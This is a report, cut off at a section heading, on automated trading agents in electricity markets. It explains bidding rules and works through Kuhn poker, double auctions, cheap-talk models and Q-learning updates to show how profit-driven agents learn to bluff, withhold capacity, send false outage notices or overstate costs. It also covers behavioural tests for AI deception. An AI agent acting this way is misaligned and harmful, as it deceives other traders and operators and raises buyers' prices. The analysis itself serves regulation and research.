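# Bluffing, information hiding and manipulation by autonomous agents in electricity markets and other auctions

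## How do automated agents trade electricity, and what can they hide?

In an electricity market, generators, battery operators, retailers and some households buy and sell power through auctions and exchanges. Each trade covers a particular period, which may be years away or start in five minutes. Automated agents now trade in many of these markets. An agent is software that chooses the price, quantity or timing of bids, or takes other market actions, by itself on behalf of a firm or household. Most agents follow rules or calculations that people wrote, while a few learn from how much money their earlier bids made.

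Market operators collect bids and calculate prices. They depend on what participants report about their own plants and plans, and can check only part of it. An agent can sometimes gain by reporting something false, holding back capacity or keeping quiet. How much it can gain depends first on the market's rules.

### Markets in a smart grid

Older grids carried power one way, from a few large stations to customers on fixed tariffs. A smart grid adds meters, data links and controllable devices, so that rooftop panels, batteries, car chargers and factories can respond to prices or to the operator's signals. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets* (Levy, Segev and colleagues, 2026) treats a home with solar panels and a battery as a trader that can buy, store or sell power whenever that is profitable. Supply must still match demand at every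 moment, and several markets together balance the two.

Europe's main wholesale auction, which sells power in bulk, takes place the day before delivery. Since 30 September 2025 it has priced power in 15-minute blocks instead of hourly ones, as Agence Europe's *EU day-ahead electricity market moves from hourly to 15-minute intervals* (2025) reported. Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM) runs its auction in real time. A staff paper on AI from AEMC, the commission that makes the NEM's rules, explains the procedure. Each generator splits its capacity across ten price bands. It fixes the ten prices the evening before, but may shift quantities between bands until just before the operator calculates which bids to accept. Traders call each such change a rebid. Every five minutes the operator accepts bids from cheapest to most expensive until it has enough power. All accepted sellers receive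 the price of the most expensive accepted offer, an arrangement economists call a uniform-price auction.

In an invented example, four sellers compete to meet demand of 110 megawatts (MW) for one hour. Each offers its whole capacity at its real running cost per megawatt-hour (MWh, one megawatt for one hour).

| Seller | Capacity | Cost per MWh | Output sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 MW | €20 | 80 MWh | €800 |
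| First rival | 40 MW | €30 | 30 MWh | €0 |
| Second rival | 40 MW | €60 | none | €0 |
| Third rival | 40 MW | €100 | none | €0 |

The operator takes all of A's output and 30 MWh from the €30 rival, so the price is €30. Buyers pay 110 × €30 = €3,300. The power cost €2,500 to produce, and the remaining €800 is A's profit.

The rules seldom require sellers to offer at cost, but AEMC gives the standard argument for why they would. It is clearest for a small seller, which gains nothing by offering above cost and risks losing the sale. Suppose a fifth seller joins with 1 MW and a cost of €25. If it offers at €25, it runs, receives €30 and makes €5. If it offers at €29, it earns the same, because another seller's offer sets the price. If it offers at €35, it sells nothing, because the €30 rival has spare capacity and is chosen first.

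The argument fails for a seller large enough to shift the price. Without Firm A, the operator in the example would have to use the €100 plant to find 110 MW. Firm A therefore has market power, which is a participant's ability to move the price profitably through its own bids. Real markets contain such firms. The AEMC calculated that the ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80% of the NEM's electricity in 2023.

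Prices also depend on how much electricity the power lines can carry. Suppose the buyers and the three rivals are in a city, A's plant is outside it, and the line between them can carry only 60 MW. A can now deliver 60 MWh. The city needs another 50 and takes 40 from the €30 rival and 10 from the €60 rival, so the price in the city rises to €60. An extra megawatt-hour at A's end of the line would still cost only €20, so a market that prices by location pays A €20 per MWh. Buyers pay €6,600, sellers receive €4,200, and the operator collects the other €2,400 as the value of the crowded line. Several American markets calculate such prices for thousands of points on the grid. Australia sets one price for each large region, and Europe sets one for each zone, often a whole country. Under any of these systems, a full line shields some sellers from competition, which AEMC lists among the sources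 of temporary regional market power.

Forecasts keep changing after the day-ahead auction, for example because clouds arrive or a turbine stops. European traders adjust their positions on the intraday market, which is usually a continuous order book. A computer matches a buy order with a sell order as soon as their prices meet, so each trade has its own price. The balancing market covers any mismatch that remains at delivery. If a wind farm sold 50 MWh but produces only 40, the grid operator buys the missing 10 MWh from someone who can respond quickly and charges the wind farm for it. The plants it holds in reserve for this are more flexible than other plants but, as Levy and colleagues point out, also more expensive and more polluting.

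The operator can also pay consumers to use less electricity, or to use it at another time, when the grid needs it. This is called demand response. The payment depends on a baseline, which is an estimate of what the consumer would have used otherwise. If a shop normally uses 30 kilowatt-hours between six and seven in the evening and uses 20 today, the programme pays for a reduction of 10. A meter measures the 20, but the 30 can only be estimated because the shop didn't actually use that much today.

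Neighbours may also trade with each other in a local double auction, where both buyers and sellers submit prices. For example, a household with spare solar power might ask for at least 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the family next door bids up to 20. The auction might set the price at 15 cents, which is better for both than trading with a utility that buys at 8 cents and sells at 30. Most local markets of this kind are still trials or simulations, but double auctions are old and common, and simulated wholesale markets for software traders also use them.

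### How an agent chooses a bid

Trading agents differ in how much of the trading rule a person sets in advance. *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024), a study by the Dutch competition and energy regulator ACM, classifies them on this basis. In the simplest case, a trader writes the complete rule, such as offering a certain volume whenever the market price meets a certain condition. In more advanced agents, the trader sets the form of the rule and the program adjusts the numbers in it as new data arrive. A self-learning algorithm also works out the form of the rule, usually from historical data. It determines which facts matter, how much weight to give each, and when to trade.

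Much battery software is of a further type, the optimiser, which uses a price forecast and the battery's physical limits to calculate the most profitable schedule of charging and discharging. It repeats the calculation when the forecast changes. The forecast may come from machine learning, but engineers write the bidding method, and it does not change in response to the results of earlier bids.

Learning agents mostly use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earned more reward become more likely. In each round, the agent observes the market, takes an action, collects a reward and updates its estimate of how good that action is. *VidyutVanika* (Ghosh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple example, a software electricity retailer. It came second in the 2018 Power Trading Agent Competition, a tournament held in a simulated smart grid. The agent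 observed one of 96 possible market situations, defined by factors such as whether it had bought too much energy and how its tariffs ranked against competitors' tariffs. It then chose one of eight actions, each a way of raising, lowering or otherwise adjusting its tariffs. Its reward was the revenue from sales to consumers, minus payments to small producers and the cost of buying the rest of its electricity wholesale.

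The agent kept a table with one number for every pair of situation and action, its estimate of the long-run reward. After each step it corrected the relevant number by a rule called Q-learning:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how far a single result moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose Firm A used such a table, again with invented numbers. Its entry for "offer all 80 MW at €20" is €700, the hour brings in €800, α is 0.1, and γ is zero because each hour stands alone. The new entry is 0.9 × 700 + 0.1 × 800 = €710. If the hour keeps bringing in €800, the entry gradually approaches €800. The entries for other offers can improve only if the agent sometimes tries them, so training includes deliberate experiments, called exploration. Ghosh and colleagues ran 100 practice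 games in each of nine line-ups of opponents. In the tournament itself, the agent took the action with the highest entry.

Newer systems tend to replace the table with a formula or a neural network, but the loop is the same. In *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading*, Abate, Liu and colleagues (2025) used historical market data to train an agent to sell solar power. Its reward weighs trading profit against penalties for imbalance. The agent consistently beat the benchmark strategies on data it had not trained on. But recorded prices do not move when the agent bids, so training on them gives it no experience of exercising market power by moving prices.

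In a live market, or in a simulation with several learners, prices react to what the agents do. Levy and colleagues model this by giving each agent its own reward and making the market's next state depend on every agent's actions. Each agent is then learning about competitors that are also changing. In *Learned Behaviors of Multiple Autonomous Agents in Smart Grid Markets*, Reddy and Veloso (2011) put several learning retailers into one simulated market and found that those which periodically increased their exploration earned more. An agent that experiments more is more likely to find a profitable trick, including one its designers would not have approved.

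The rewards in these designs include no term for honesty. The imbalance penalty comes closest, because it charges the agent for selling power that is never delivered. That gives the agent some reason to be accurate about volumes, but not about costs.

A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions from instructions and market data, and connected software turns the model's text into a bid. The owner states the goal in words instead of writing a reward formula. The model usually stays the same from one auction to the next, but its input may include a record of earlier rounds, so the agent can adapt without retraining. Its behavior depends on the wording of the instructions and on the model's general training. A language-model agent could also mislead through text, such as an outage notice, the stated reason for a rebid or a message to a trading partner, whereas a Q-learning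 agent that controls only prices and quantities can mislead only through those.

### How far automated bidding has spread

Automation has gone furthest among batteries and renewables. *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin*, published in August 2026 by the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), reports that auto-bidding accounts for the "vast majority" of rebids by renewable and battery plants in Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM). The AER defines auto-bidding as the use of a computer algorithm with pre-defined instructions to settle at least part of a bid with little or no human intervention. Modo Energy (2025), a firm that analyses battery revenues, counted 5,000 energy bids a day in the NEM in 2021 and 30,000 in 2025, and attributes much of the rise to batteries. Declan Kelly of the electricity retailer Flow Power writes in WattClarity's *Bidding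 algorithms* that every large battery in the NEM uses some form of bidding platform, and that a battery without one would need a large team of traders or would lose to its competitors.

People still seem to set the software's aims. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) says that in most battery rebids an algorithm carries out a human's intention, working out and sending the bids after a trader changes a setting. Tesla (2026) describes its Autobidder product similarly, with the owner setting price thresholds, limits on the battery's charge and priorities among services. Both companies sell bidding software and were arguing against tighter rules for it, so they had reason to stress the human role. But the AER's own definition, which refers to pre-defined instructions, also supports their account.

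In Europe, automated systems reportedly executed 44% of the volume on EPEX, one of the largest power exchanges, in 2020 and 70% in 2024. These commonly cited figures are repeated in *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), published by ACER, the EU agency that monitors wholesale energy trading under the REMIT regulation. S&P Global (2023) reported that 59% of EPEX's continuous trading volume in 2022 came through software interfaces, and quoted the head of an algorithmic trading platform, who warned that an order sent this way may still come from a person. The three percentages rise so evenly that they may well all measure trading through software interfaces. If so, 70% is closer to an upper limit on the share of trading decided by automated systems than to a measure of it.

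Official registers are of limited help in identifying algorithmic traders. Companies that trade by algorithm in the EU must declare it, but ACER found that only 671 of 21,169 registered market participants, about 3%, had done so. A few very active firms can account for a large share of the volume, so the true number of algorithmic traders could also be fairly low, but ACER does not interpret the figure that way. It contrasts the figure with what its own market analysts observe and reminds companies of their duty to notify.

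ACM's *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*, which announced the results of a 2024 survey, concluded that most algorithms still followed rules with parameters set by traders and that self-learning ones were arriving slowly. The survey covered only a dozen firms that used or developed algorithms for power trading. Some of them used machine learning, mainly to produce forecasts and trading signals for a person or another program. In power trading, but not in gas, they also used it in algorithms that decided on trades themselves. A later check of company documents, reported in ACM's *Energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed* in December 2025, found that firms increasingly relied on algorithms for both forecasts and automated decisions, but did not report how many of the algorithms learned. In August 2026, ACER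 still described algorithmic trading to the public as programs that execute pre-defined instructions.

There is even less public evidence of language models in live trading. *Beyond the hype*, an undated article by Centrica Energy, a large energy trader, describes their use in contract analysis, invoicing, policy monitoring and reporting, and says they have not yet reshaped trading strategies. This is weak evidence because it is one firm's opinion, and a competitor with a profitable language-model trader would probably not advertise it.

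Automation is further along in some places than in others. *Set it and forget it* (Bonner, 2026) reported an analysis by the company Gridmatic, which concluded that California battery operators were losing millions by leaving their bids unchanged. Gridmatic has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In Britain, *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), a government-commissioned review of AI in clean energy, found the use of AI across the power system "partial rather than systemic" and judged that autonomous grid operation was not yet mature or common in any country.

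The typical automated bidder in 2026 is an optimiser or a set of rules that runs within limits set by a person. Learning agents also trade power, but nobody has published how many. Most of what researchers know about how these agents behave comes from simulation.

### What each party knows and others do not

An agent can hide only what economists call private information, which is what one participant knows and others do not, such as its costs, available capacity or planned consumption.

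Anyone can look up the price of gas, but a gas plant's efficiency and the terms of its fuel contract are private. A battery's costs are harder to judge from outside. Tesla explains that a battery's cost is an opportunity cost, meaning what it gives up later by selling now. For example, a battery charges at €15 at noon, and its owner expects a price of €90 at seven in the evening. Selling at three o'clock for €60 would bring in €45 more than the charging cost, but it would still be a mistake because the same energy could earn €90 at seven. Ignoring losses and wear, the battery's honest offer at three is therefore about €90. To check that offer, an outsider needs to know how much charge the battery holds and what its owner's forecast was at the time, and both are private. Tesla notes that the charge can also change abruptly when the operator uses the battery to steady the grid.

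Forecasts are valuable in their own right. Modo Energy found that battery revenue depended on accurate predictions of market conditions, and that frequent rebidding alone did not raise it. A wind farm's owner may also be able to predict tomorrow's output better than the grid operator can. Outages are more clearly private information, because plant staff know at once whether a pump has failed, while everyone else relies on a notice. EU rules require companies to publish unplanned outages that would affect prices, but other traders mostly have to trust that the notices are true.

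Electricity consumers also have private information, such as when a household will charge its car or which shift a factory will cancel. Levy and colleagues split consumption into a nominal part, which does not depend on prices, and a flexible part, which does. A system operator can estimate the nominal part from past data, but the flexible part depends on equipment and plans the operator may know nothing about. If thousands of home batteries react to the same price at once, the forecast for the whole area can be wrong even if nobody has made a false statement.

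AEMC's staff argue that operators should withhold some market data to protect buyers. Detailed data help a generator to bid efficiently, but they also help it to predict its rivals, and generators that can predict each other can more easily keep prices high together. The paper recommends releasing only the data that efficient bidding requires, and warns operators against inadvertently revealing a competitor's ability to store or generate power.

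### Bluffing, withholding and honest mistakes

A **bluff** is an action or statement that suggests a false private position, chosen because the bluffer benefits if others believe it. **Information hiding** means withholding information that others would act on, whether or not there is a duty to disclose it. The two can overlap, but an agent can hide information without saying anything untrue.

**Withholding** means offering less capacity than is available, or offering it at a price too high to be accepted, to raise the market price. If Firm A offers only 60 of its 80 MW in the four-plant hour, the operator needs the €60 rival, and the whole market pays €60. Buyers in the city paid the same price when the line was full, so they could not tell from the price alone whether a full line or withholding had caused it.

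**Market manipulation** is conduct that distorts prices or payments through false signals or artificial conditions, though legal definitions vary by jurisdiction. A bluff aimed at the market can be manipulation. Whether withholding counts depends on the law and on whether it comes with a false signal.

In **tacit collusion**, competitors keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects undercutting to be punished. That expectation is essential but easy to overlook, as it is in an example that AEMC's staff present as a simple case of algorithmic collusion. Two booksellers on Amazon set their prices by formula, one at 1.27 times the competing price and the other at 0.9983 times. Every full round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and a textbook about flies reached 23 million US dollars. This fits the definition poorly, because the price rose through two careless formulas reacting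 to each other, neither formula punished anyone, and nobody was likely to buy at that price. High prices from interacting algorithms are a reason to look for collusion, but they do not prove it.

None of these definitions requires a conscious plan. In a learning agent, "chosen because it pays" can simply mean that the action earned more in training and so became more likely. Telling the kinds of conduct apart in practice requires facts about the participant's real position, as four invented cases show.

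The battery described above offers power at €90 in the afternoon, when the market price is €60, and so sells nothing. To an outsider, this looks like withholding. The offer is honest if the owner expects the price to reach €90 in the evening. The same offer is withholding if the owner forecasts an evening price of €50 and also has a wind farm that profits from a higher afternoon price.

Firm A announces that a fault has taken 20 MW out of service, but the equipment works. A has withheld capacity and also bluffed, because the notice misrepresents A's position and is profitable only if others believe it. The notice is also manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word, because it sends a false signal to the whole market. If the fault had been real, A could have published the same notice and the price would have moved by the same amount, without anyone doing anything wrong.

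Suppose a family installs a battery and tells no one. Its evening demand disappears from the grid, so the operator's forecast for the street is wrong. The family has hidden information but meant no harm, and if no rule requires it to register the battery, it has broken none. But if the family then joins a demand response programme and answers "none" to a question about batteries on the form, it has made a false statement, and money may depend on that statement.

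Finally, suppose a wind farm forecasts 50 MWh and produces 35. Wind forecasts are often wrong, so a single miss isn't evidence of deception. Australian rules forbid false or misleading bids but, as AEMC notes, let a generator rebid on expectations it genuinely holds, even unreasonable ones. A pattern of errors is more informative. Honest errors should go in both directions, or at least be unrelated to the owner's gain. If the farm's forecasts are too high mainly in the hours when overforecasting is profitable, the most likely explanations are that the owner is bluffing or that training rewarded the agent for overforecasting.

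## Why would a profit-maximising agent learn to bluff?

An agent can learn to bluff without being programmed to, because bluffing is sometimes the most profitable strategy. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when this is the case. Its standard example is a card game small enough to solve by hand.

### Bluffing in three-card poker

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) reduces poker to two players and three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in an ante of one chip and draws a card. The first player then bets one more chip or checks, passing without a bet. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet. A player facing a bet either calls, by matching it, or folds and loses the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins all the chips.

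Each player's card is private information. A bet suggests a good card, so betting with the jack is a bluff. The jack can never win a comparison, so the bet wins money only if the other player folds.

Suppose the first player bets the jack with probability α (no relation to the learning rate above) and the king with probability β. The second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player must have the jack or the king, and the deal made both equally likely. There are three chips on the table, two antes and the bet, and a call costs one. Calling therefore wins 3 against the jack and loses 1 against the king, so its average result is proportional to

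3 × α − 1 × β

If this is positive, the second player should always call, and if it is negative, always fold. To leave nothing to exploit, the first player must make it zero, which requires β = 3α. The first player therefore bets three times as often with a king as with a jack, so one bet in four is a bluff. Since β cannot exceed 1, α cannot exceed 1/3. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker programs that learn to exploit weak play, uses this solution with α = 1/3 as its reference strategy.

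The table shows the second player's position, holding the queen, when the first player always bets the king.

| Probability of betting the jack | Share of bets that are bluffs | Average result of calling with the queen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | loses 1 chip |
| 1/3 | 25% | breaks even |
| 1 | 50% | wins 1 chip |

If the first player always bluffed with the jack, the opponent would always call, and the player would lose two chips instead of one. A first player who never bluffed would also lose out, because an opponent holding the queen would then fold to every bet. The player would win only the ante with the king, and would miss the chance to bluff successfully with the jack whenever the opponent held the queen.

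The second player's best reply is to call with the queen a third of the time. If the first player has the jack, checking loses one chip. Bluffing wins one chip if the second player folds, which is two chips better than checking, and loses two if the second player calls, which is one chip worse. Bluffing is therefore better than checking as long as the chance of a call is below two thirds. The second player holds the king half the time and always calls with it, and calling with the queen a third of the time adds another sixth, so the chance of a call is exactly two thirds. Neither player can now gain by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

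A player can also mislead with a strong card. Whenever α is below 1/3, the first player sometimes checks with the king, which Kuhn called underbidding. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) counts both this trap and the bluff among the deceptive elements of equilibrium play. The trap is a form of information hiding. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives the example of a player who bets the king a third of the time and never bets the other cards. After a check, the chance that this player has the king falls from 1/3 to 1/4, if the opponent's own card is ignored. If the player always bet the king, a check would rule it out.

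The first player can do equally well without bluffing, by setting α to zero and always checking at first. Kuhn found that the second player, however, has only one optimal strategy, which includes bluffing by betting the jack a third of the time after a check. This strategy wins the second player an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn's payoff table implies that a second player who never bluffs will lose at least 1/18 of a chip per hand to an opponent who takes full advantage.

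Kuhn also varied the size of the bet and found that bluffing disappears once the bet is twice the ante. At that size, a bluff risks as much as it can gain, and half the time the opponent holds the king and calls.

Full-scale poker is too large to solve this way, but programs have learned to bluff in it. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em in 2017. Pluribus, which the university developed with Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both learned their basic strategy by self-play, playing enormous numbers of hands against copies of themselves. The training method estimated what each possible action would have earned and made the better ones more likely. Neither program was given examples of human bluffs, and both learned to bluff because it won chips.

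### Overstated costs in a two-sided auction

In poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas trade can benefit both sides. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies private information in trade, using a model of a double auction with one seller and one buyer, much like the solar household and its neighbour.

Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each trader knows only their own figure. The seller submits an asking price and the buyer a bid, both sealed. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between. In equilibrium they use these formulas:

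ask = (2/3) × cost + 5.83

bid = (2/3) × value + 4.17

To see why, suppose the buyer follows the second formula. Bids then spread evenly between 10.83 and 17.50. If the seller raises the ask by a tiny amount, the price rises by half that amount in every sale that still goes through, which means every case where the bid lies between the ask and 17.50. But the seller loses the sales where the bid only just reached the ask, and each of those was worth the ask minus the cost. The gain and the loss balance when

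(17.50 − ask) / 2 = ask − cost

Solving for the ask gives (2 × cost + 17.50) / 3, which is the first formula. The buyer's calculation mirrors it. Asks start at 12.50, so the buyer's condition is (bid − 12.50) / 2 = value − bid, which gives the second formula. Each formula is the best reply to the other. (A seller whose cost is above 17.50 or a buyer whose value is below 12.50 has no chance of trading, so their figures don't matter.)

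Now take a cost of 15 cents and a value of 17. Honest traders would agree on 16 and gain one cent each. In equilibrium, the seller asks 15.83 and the buyer bids 15.50, so they do not trade and miss out on the two-cent gain. The bid reaches the ask only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 2.50 cents. This rules out about 44% of worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gains.

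Both traders would earn more on average if both were honest, but a trader earns less by being honest when the other is not. Against a buyer who follows the formula, a seller with a cost of 15 earns 0.31 cents on average by asking 15.83 and 0.23 cents by asking 15.

Unlike a bluff in poker, the seller's overstatement can pay without giving anyone a false belief. The buyer bids without seeing the ask, and anyone who knows the formula can work back from an ask of 15.83 to a cost of 15. The overstatement pays because the auction calculates the price from the ask as submitted. In electricity markets, a false outage notice can earn money by misleading other traders, while an inflated figure in a payment formula can earn money even if everybody suspects it.

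The incentive to overstate weakens as the number of traders grows, for the same reasons that lead a small seller to offer at cost. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2015) studied a related double auction, in which the buyers' side sets the price, and concluded that strategic bidding does little harm to efficiency even in small markets. This is reassuring for a neighbourhood market with a few dozen homes, but less so where a full power line leaves only one or two sellers who can deliver.

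### When others can believe a statement

Traders also make statements that are not bids, such as forecasts and explanations. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it is free and nobody can enforce its truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a profit-maximiser's cheap talk can still carry some information, and that the amount depends on how closely the two sides' interests align.

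In an invented example, a wind farm tells the grid operator how much it expects to produce, and the operator reserves space on a power line. Any output from 0 to 100 MW is equally likely. The operator wants to reserve exactly the expected output, but the farm wants 10 MW more as a safety margin. The harm to each grows with the square of the gap between the reservation and what it wants.

If the operator believed every figure, the farm would add 10 to each one. The operator would learn to subtract 10, the farm would add 20, and so on. Precise reports therefore cannot remain credible, but vague ones can. Suppose the farm says only "below 30" or "above 30", and the operator reserves the middle of each range, 15 or 65. A farm that expects exactly 30 would like a reservation of 40, which is 25 away from both, so it has no preference. A farm prefers 15 if it expects less than 30, and 65 if it expects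 more. Both statements are then true, so the operator can believe them.

Crawford and Sobel worked out the general limit for cases like this. If b is the difference in interests as a fraction of the whole range, the number of distinct credible messages is the largest whole number N for which

2 × b × N × (N − 1) < 1

Here b = 0.1, so N is 2. If the farm wanted only 4 MW extra, N would be 4. At 25 MW or more, N is 1 and the operator learns nothing, which economists call babbling. Babbling can happen even when interests agree, because the farm has no reason to say anything meaningful if nobody listens.

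If the farm reported 100 MW every day, the operator would ignore the report and reserve the average, 50 MW. The farm would then have too little space on the windiest days, when it really would produce 100 MW. As with the jack, bluffing earns money only if the agent is truthful often enough to be believed.

Repeated dealings can make statements more credible. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation, repeated interaction and a reliable record among the sources of credibility identified in earlier research.

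*Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (2012) describes one way longer conversations can limit lying. The receiver acts on the sender's announcements but keeps count of them, and stops listening if they are too obviously skewed. The sender could still save a few false announcements for the days when they are most valuable.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with models in which the receiver can verify information, so the sender can withhold it but cannot lie. Withholding information then arouses suspicion. If a battery owner could easily prove that the battery is full but doesn't, a buyer has reason to suspect that it isn't.

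### How a reward update strengthens a misreport

The calculations so far assume players who reason about each other. A learning agent can arrive at similar behavior without doing so.

In this example, the seller again has a cost of 15, and buyers bid their real values. The seller's agent keeps a Q-learning table like the one described earlier, with one entry for asking 15 and another for asking 16.67. The second entry is currently 0.60 cents, and the learning rate is 0.1. If a buyer bids 19, the price is 17.83 and the profit is 2.83, so the entry rises to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 2.83 = 0.82. If the next buyer bids 16, there is no sale and the entry falls to 0.74. Over many rounds it settles around 0.83, while the entry for the honest ask of 15 settles around 0.63, so the agent asks 16.67.

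The overstated cost has the larger number beside it in the table, which contains nothing about the buyer, what the buyer thinks or whether a stated cost is true.

Once sellers overstate, buyers have reason to adjust too. Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, wrote a program that repeatedly calculates each side's best reply to the other. Starting from honest bidding in this auction, it reached the Chatterjee–Samuelson formulas after several rounds. Because the program calculates exact best replies instead of learning from experience, its result shows which bids the incentives favour, but a learner with limited experience may settle on different ones.

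Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, tested a Q-learning algorithm as the sender in a cheap-talk game. The sender observed a number between 0 and 1, chose a message and received a reward that depended only on how close the receiver's action came to the one the sender wanted. In some simulations the sender wanted an action 0.1 higher than the receiver did, the same proportion as the wind farm's 10 MW. The receiver always knew the sender's current strategy and chose the best response to it.

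The sender learned to exaggerate. It sent the same message for all the highest numbers. For lower numbers, it kept learning to send the message that belonged to a higher number. The receiver then discounted that message, and the sender switched to another. Calvano and colleagues proved that this process never settles into an equilibrium if the sender's and receiver's interests differ enough.

The messages stayed informative despite the constant exaggeration, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel model. But this result depends heavily on the receiver adapting as fast as the sender. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a slower receiver would get less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. A grid operator that reviews its forecasting rules once a year, while agents adjust theirs every day, would be much closer to the slower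 receiver.

The exaggeration in this experiment was emergent, meaning that the reward was not designed to produce it. Other experiments were designed to produce deception. Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, trained a robber to reach one of several exits while a police officer guessed which one and sent reinforcements. They shaped the rewards to encourage deception in the robber and inference in the officer. The robber lost points when the officer had recently reinforced the real exit. If the robber's last step brought it closer to only one exit, the officer earned points for sending units there, whether or not it was the real one. This rewarded the officer for following the robber's movements, which made feints more likely to work.

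Such experiments show that learning algorithms can find deceptive strategies when designers set up conditions that favour deception. They are weak evidence of whether an agent would do so when its only reward is trading profit. Better evidence comes from experiments that reward the agent only for its payoff and allow its opponent to stop believing it.

### Is it deception?

To deceive usually means to intentionally make someone believe something that the deceiver does not believe. A table of numbers seems to have neither intentions nor beliefs. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines both through behavior, so that the definition of deception can apply to software.

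*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains the test for intention. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would be willing to switch if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, a defender may be strong or weak, and its opponent attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender stands its ground even when weak. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat, so it stands its ground to prevent an attack.

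The same test works on Firm A's false fault notice. Engineers could retrain A's agent in a simulation where the price rises to €60 whatever A announces. If the agent then stops reporting faults and sells all 80 MW, the price rise was its reason for the false notice. The test doesn't require access to the agent's inner workings, and it applies equally to a firm, a person or a Q-table.

Some would object that the behavioral definition treats learned habits and intentional deception too much alike. The eye-shaped spots on a moth's wings scare off birds, and evolution kept them for that reason, but few people would say the moth intends anything. On this view, deception requires some representation of the other party's mind, and a Q-learner that overstates a cost has only picked up a profitable habit. A defender of the definition can answer that the victim loses the same amount either way, and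 that changing the reward would change the Q-learner's habit, which is not true of the moth's wings.

The test also requires someone to decide what an honest policy would be, for comparison. This is obvious for a fault notice. It is less obvious for an ask of 15.83 when the cost is 15, because most auctions don't require sellers to state their costs. Whether the ask is a false statement or just a price depends on whether the rules treat it as a statement of cost.

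If deception requires a false belief, an equilibrium bluff may not count as deception, because the opponent already knows how often to expect one. A poker player who knows that one bet in four is a bluff, and folds, has made a reasonable decision on accurate odds. The player did not know whether this bet was a bluff but believed nothing false, and the bluff still won the pot. Real traders rarely know so exactly how often their rivals bluff, so bluffs in a market are more likely to create false beliefs.

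Some agents do model other minds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that poker programs such as ReBeL work with probabilities for each player's hidden cards, calculated from the betting and the players' strategies. Such a program represents what an opponent could infer, so the objection about missing beliefs is much weaker against it.

The answer to this dispute makes little difference to predicting what a trading agent will do, but it matters more for assigning blame, since liability under some laws depends on what a trader intended.

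### What makes bluffing pay

An agent can learn to bluff only if it has private information that can affect what others do or what the agent is paid. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists unequal information among the main risk factors in systems of many agents, because it can lead to deception and conflict. An agent has no opportunity to bluff about anything a reliable public meter measures. The 1 MW seller in the earlier example had no opportunity either, because misstating its cost couldn't move the price.

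Private information does little harm when both sides want the same thing. Calvano and colleagues also tested a sender whose interests matched the receiver's. Even when it started with meaningless messages, it learned a language that delivered at least 98% of the possible benefit. The small loss came from experimentation, which made the receiver cautious about every message and so gave the sender a reason to exaggerate a little, despite their shared interests.

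Where interests differ, much depends on verification. A misreport pays on average if

chance of detection < gain / (gain + loss)

Here the gain is how much more the agent earns than it would by being honest if the misreport succeeds, and the loss is how much less it earns if somebody catches it. For the jack, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, which gives the two thirds found above. If a false notice would bring in €800 and detection would cost €8,000, the threshold is about 9%. Weak checks can therefore deter false notices if the penalty is large.

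That holds for an owner who weighs the risks, but a learning agent responds only to penalties included in its reward. If a regulator fines the company two years later and nobody feeds the fine into the training, the agent's table still shows €800 for the false notice. An agent also learns nothing from a penalty so rare that it never occurred in training. In both cases, the owner has to build the penalty into the reward or block the action.

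The last condition is a reward for profit alone. Such a reward does not always favor misreporting. When Reeves and Wellman gave their program a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid, honest bidding was the best reply to every strategy. But where misreporting is profitable, an agent rewarded only for profit has no reason to avoid it. Hammond and colleagues warn that the way people select agents can also favor undesirable behavior. A firm that tries ten trading programs and keeps the most profitable one may end up with one that bluffs, even if none of the ten learned anything after it was installed.

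## Do learning generators withhold supply and keep prices high?

In simulations, learning generators often withhold supply and keep prices high. An agent that learns only from its own profit can quickly learn to withhold supply without help from competitors if its generator has market power. It is harder to establish whether several such agents also learn to keep prices high together, because the same high price can come from one firm's market power, tacit collusion, or agents that stopped learning too soon.

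### How one agent learns to withhold

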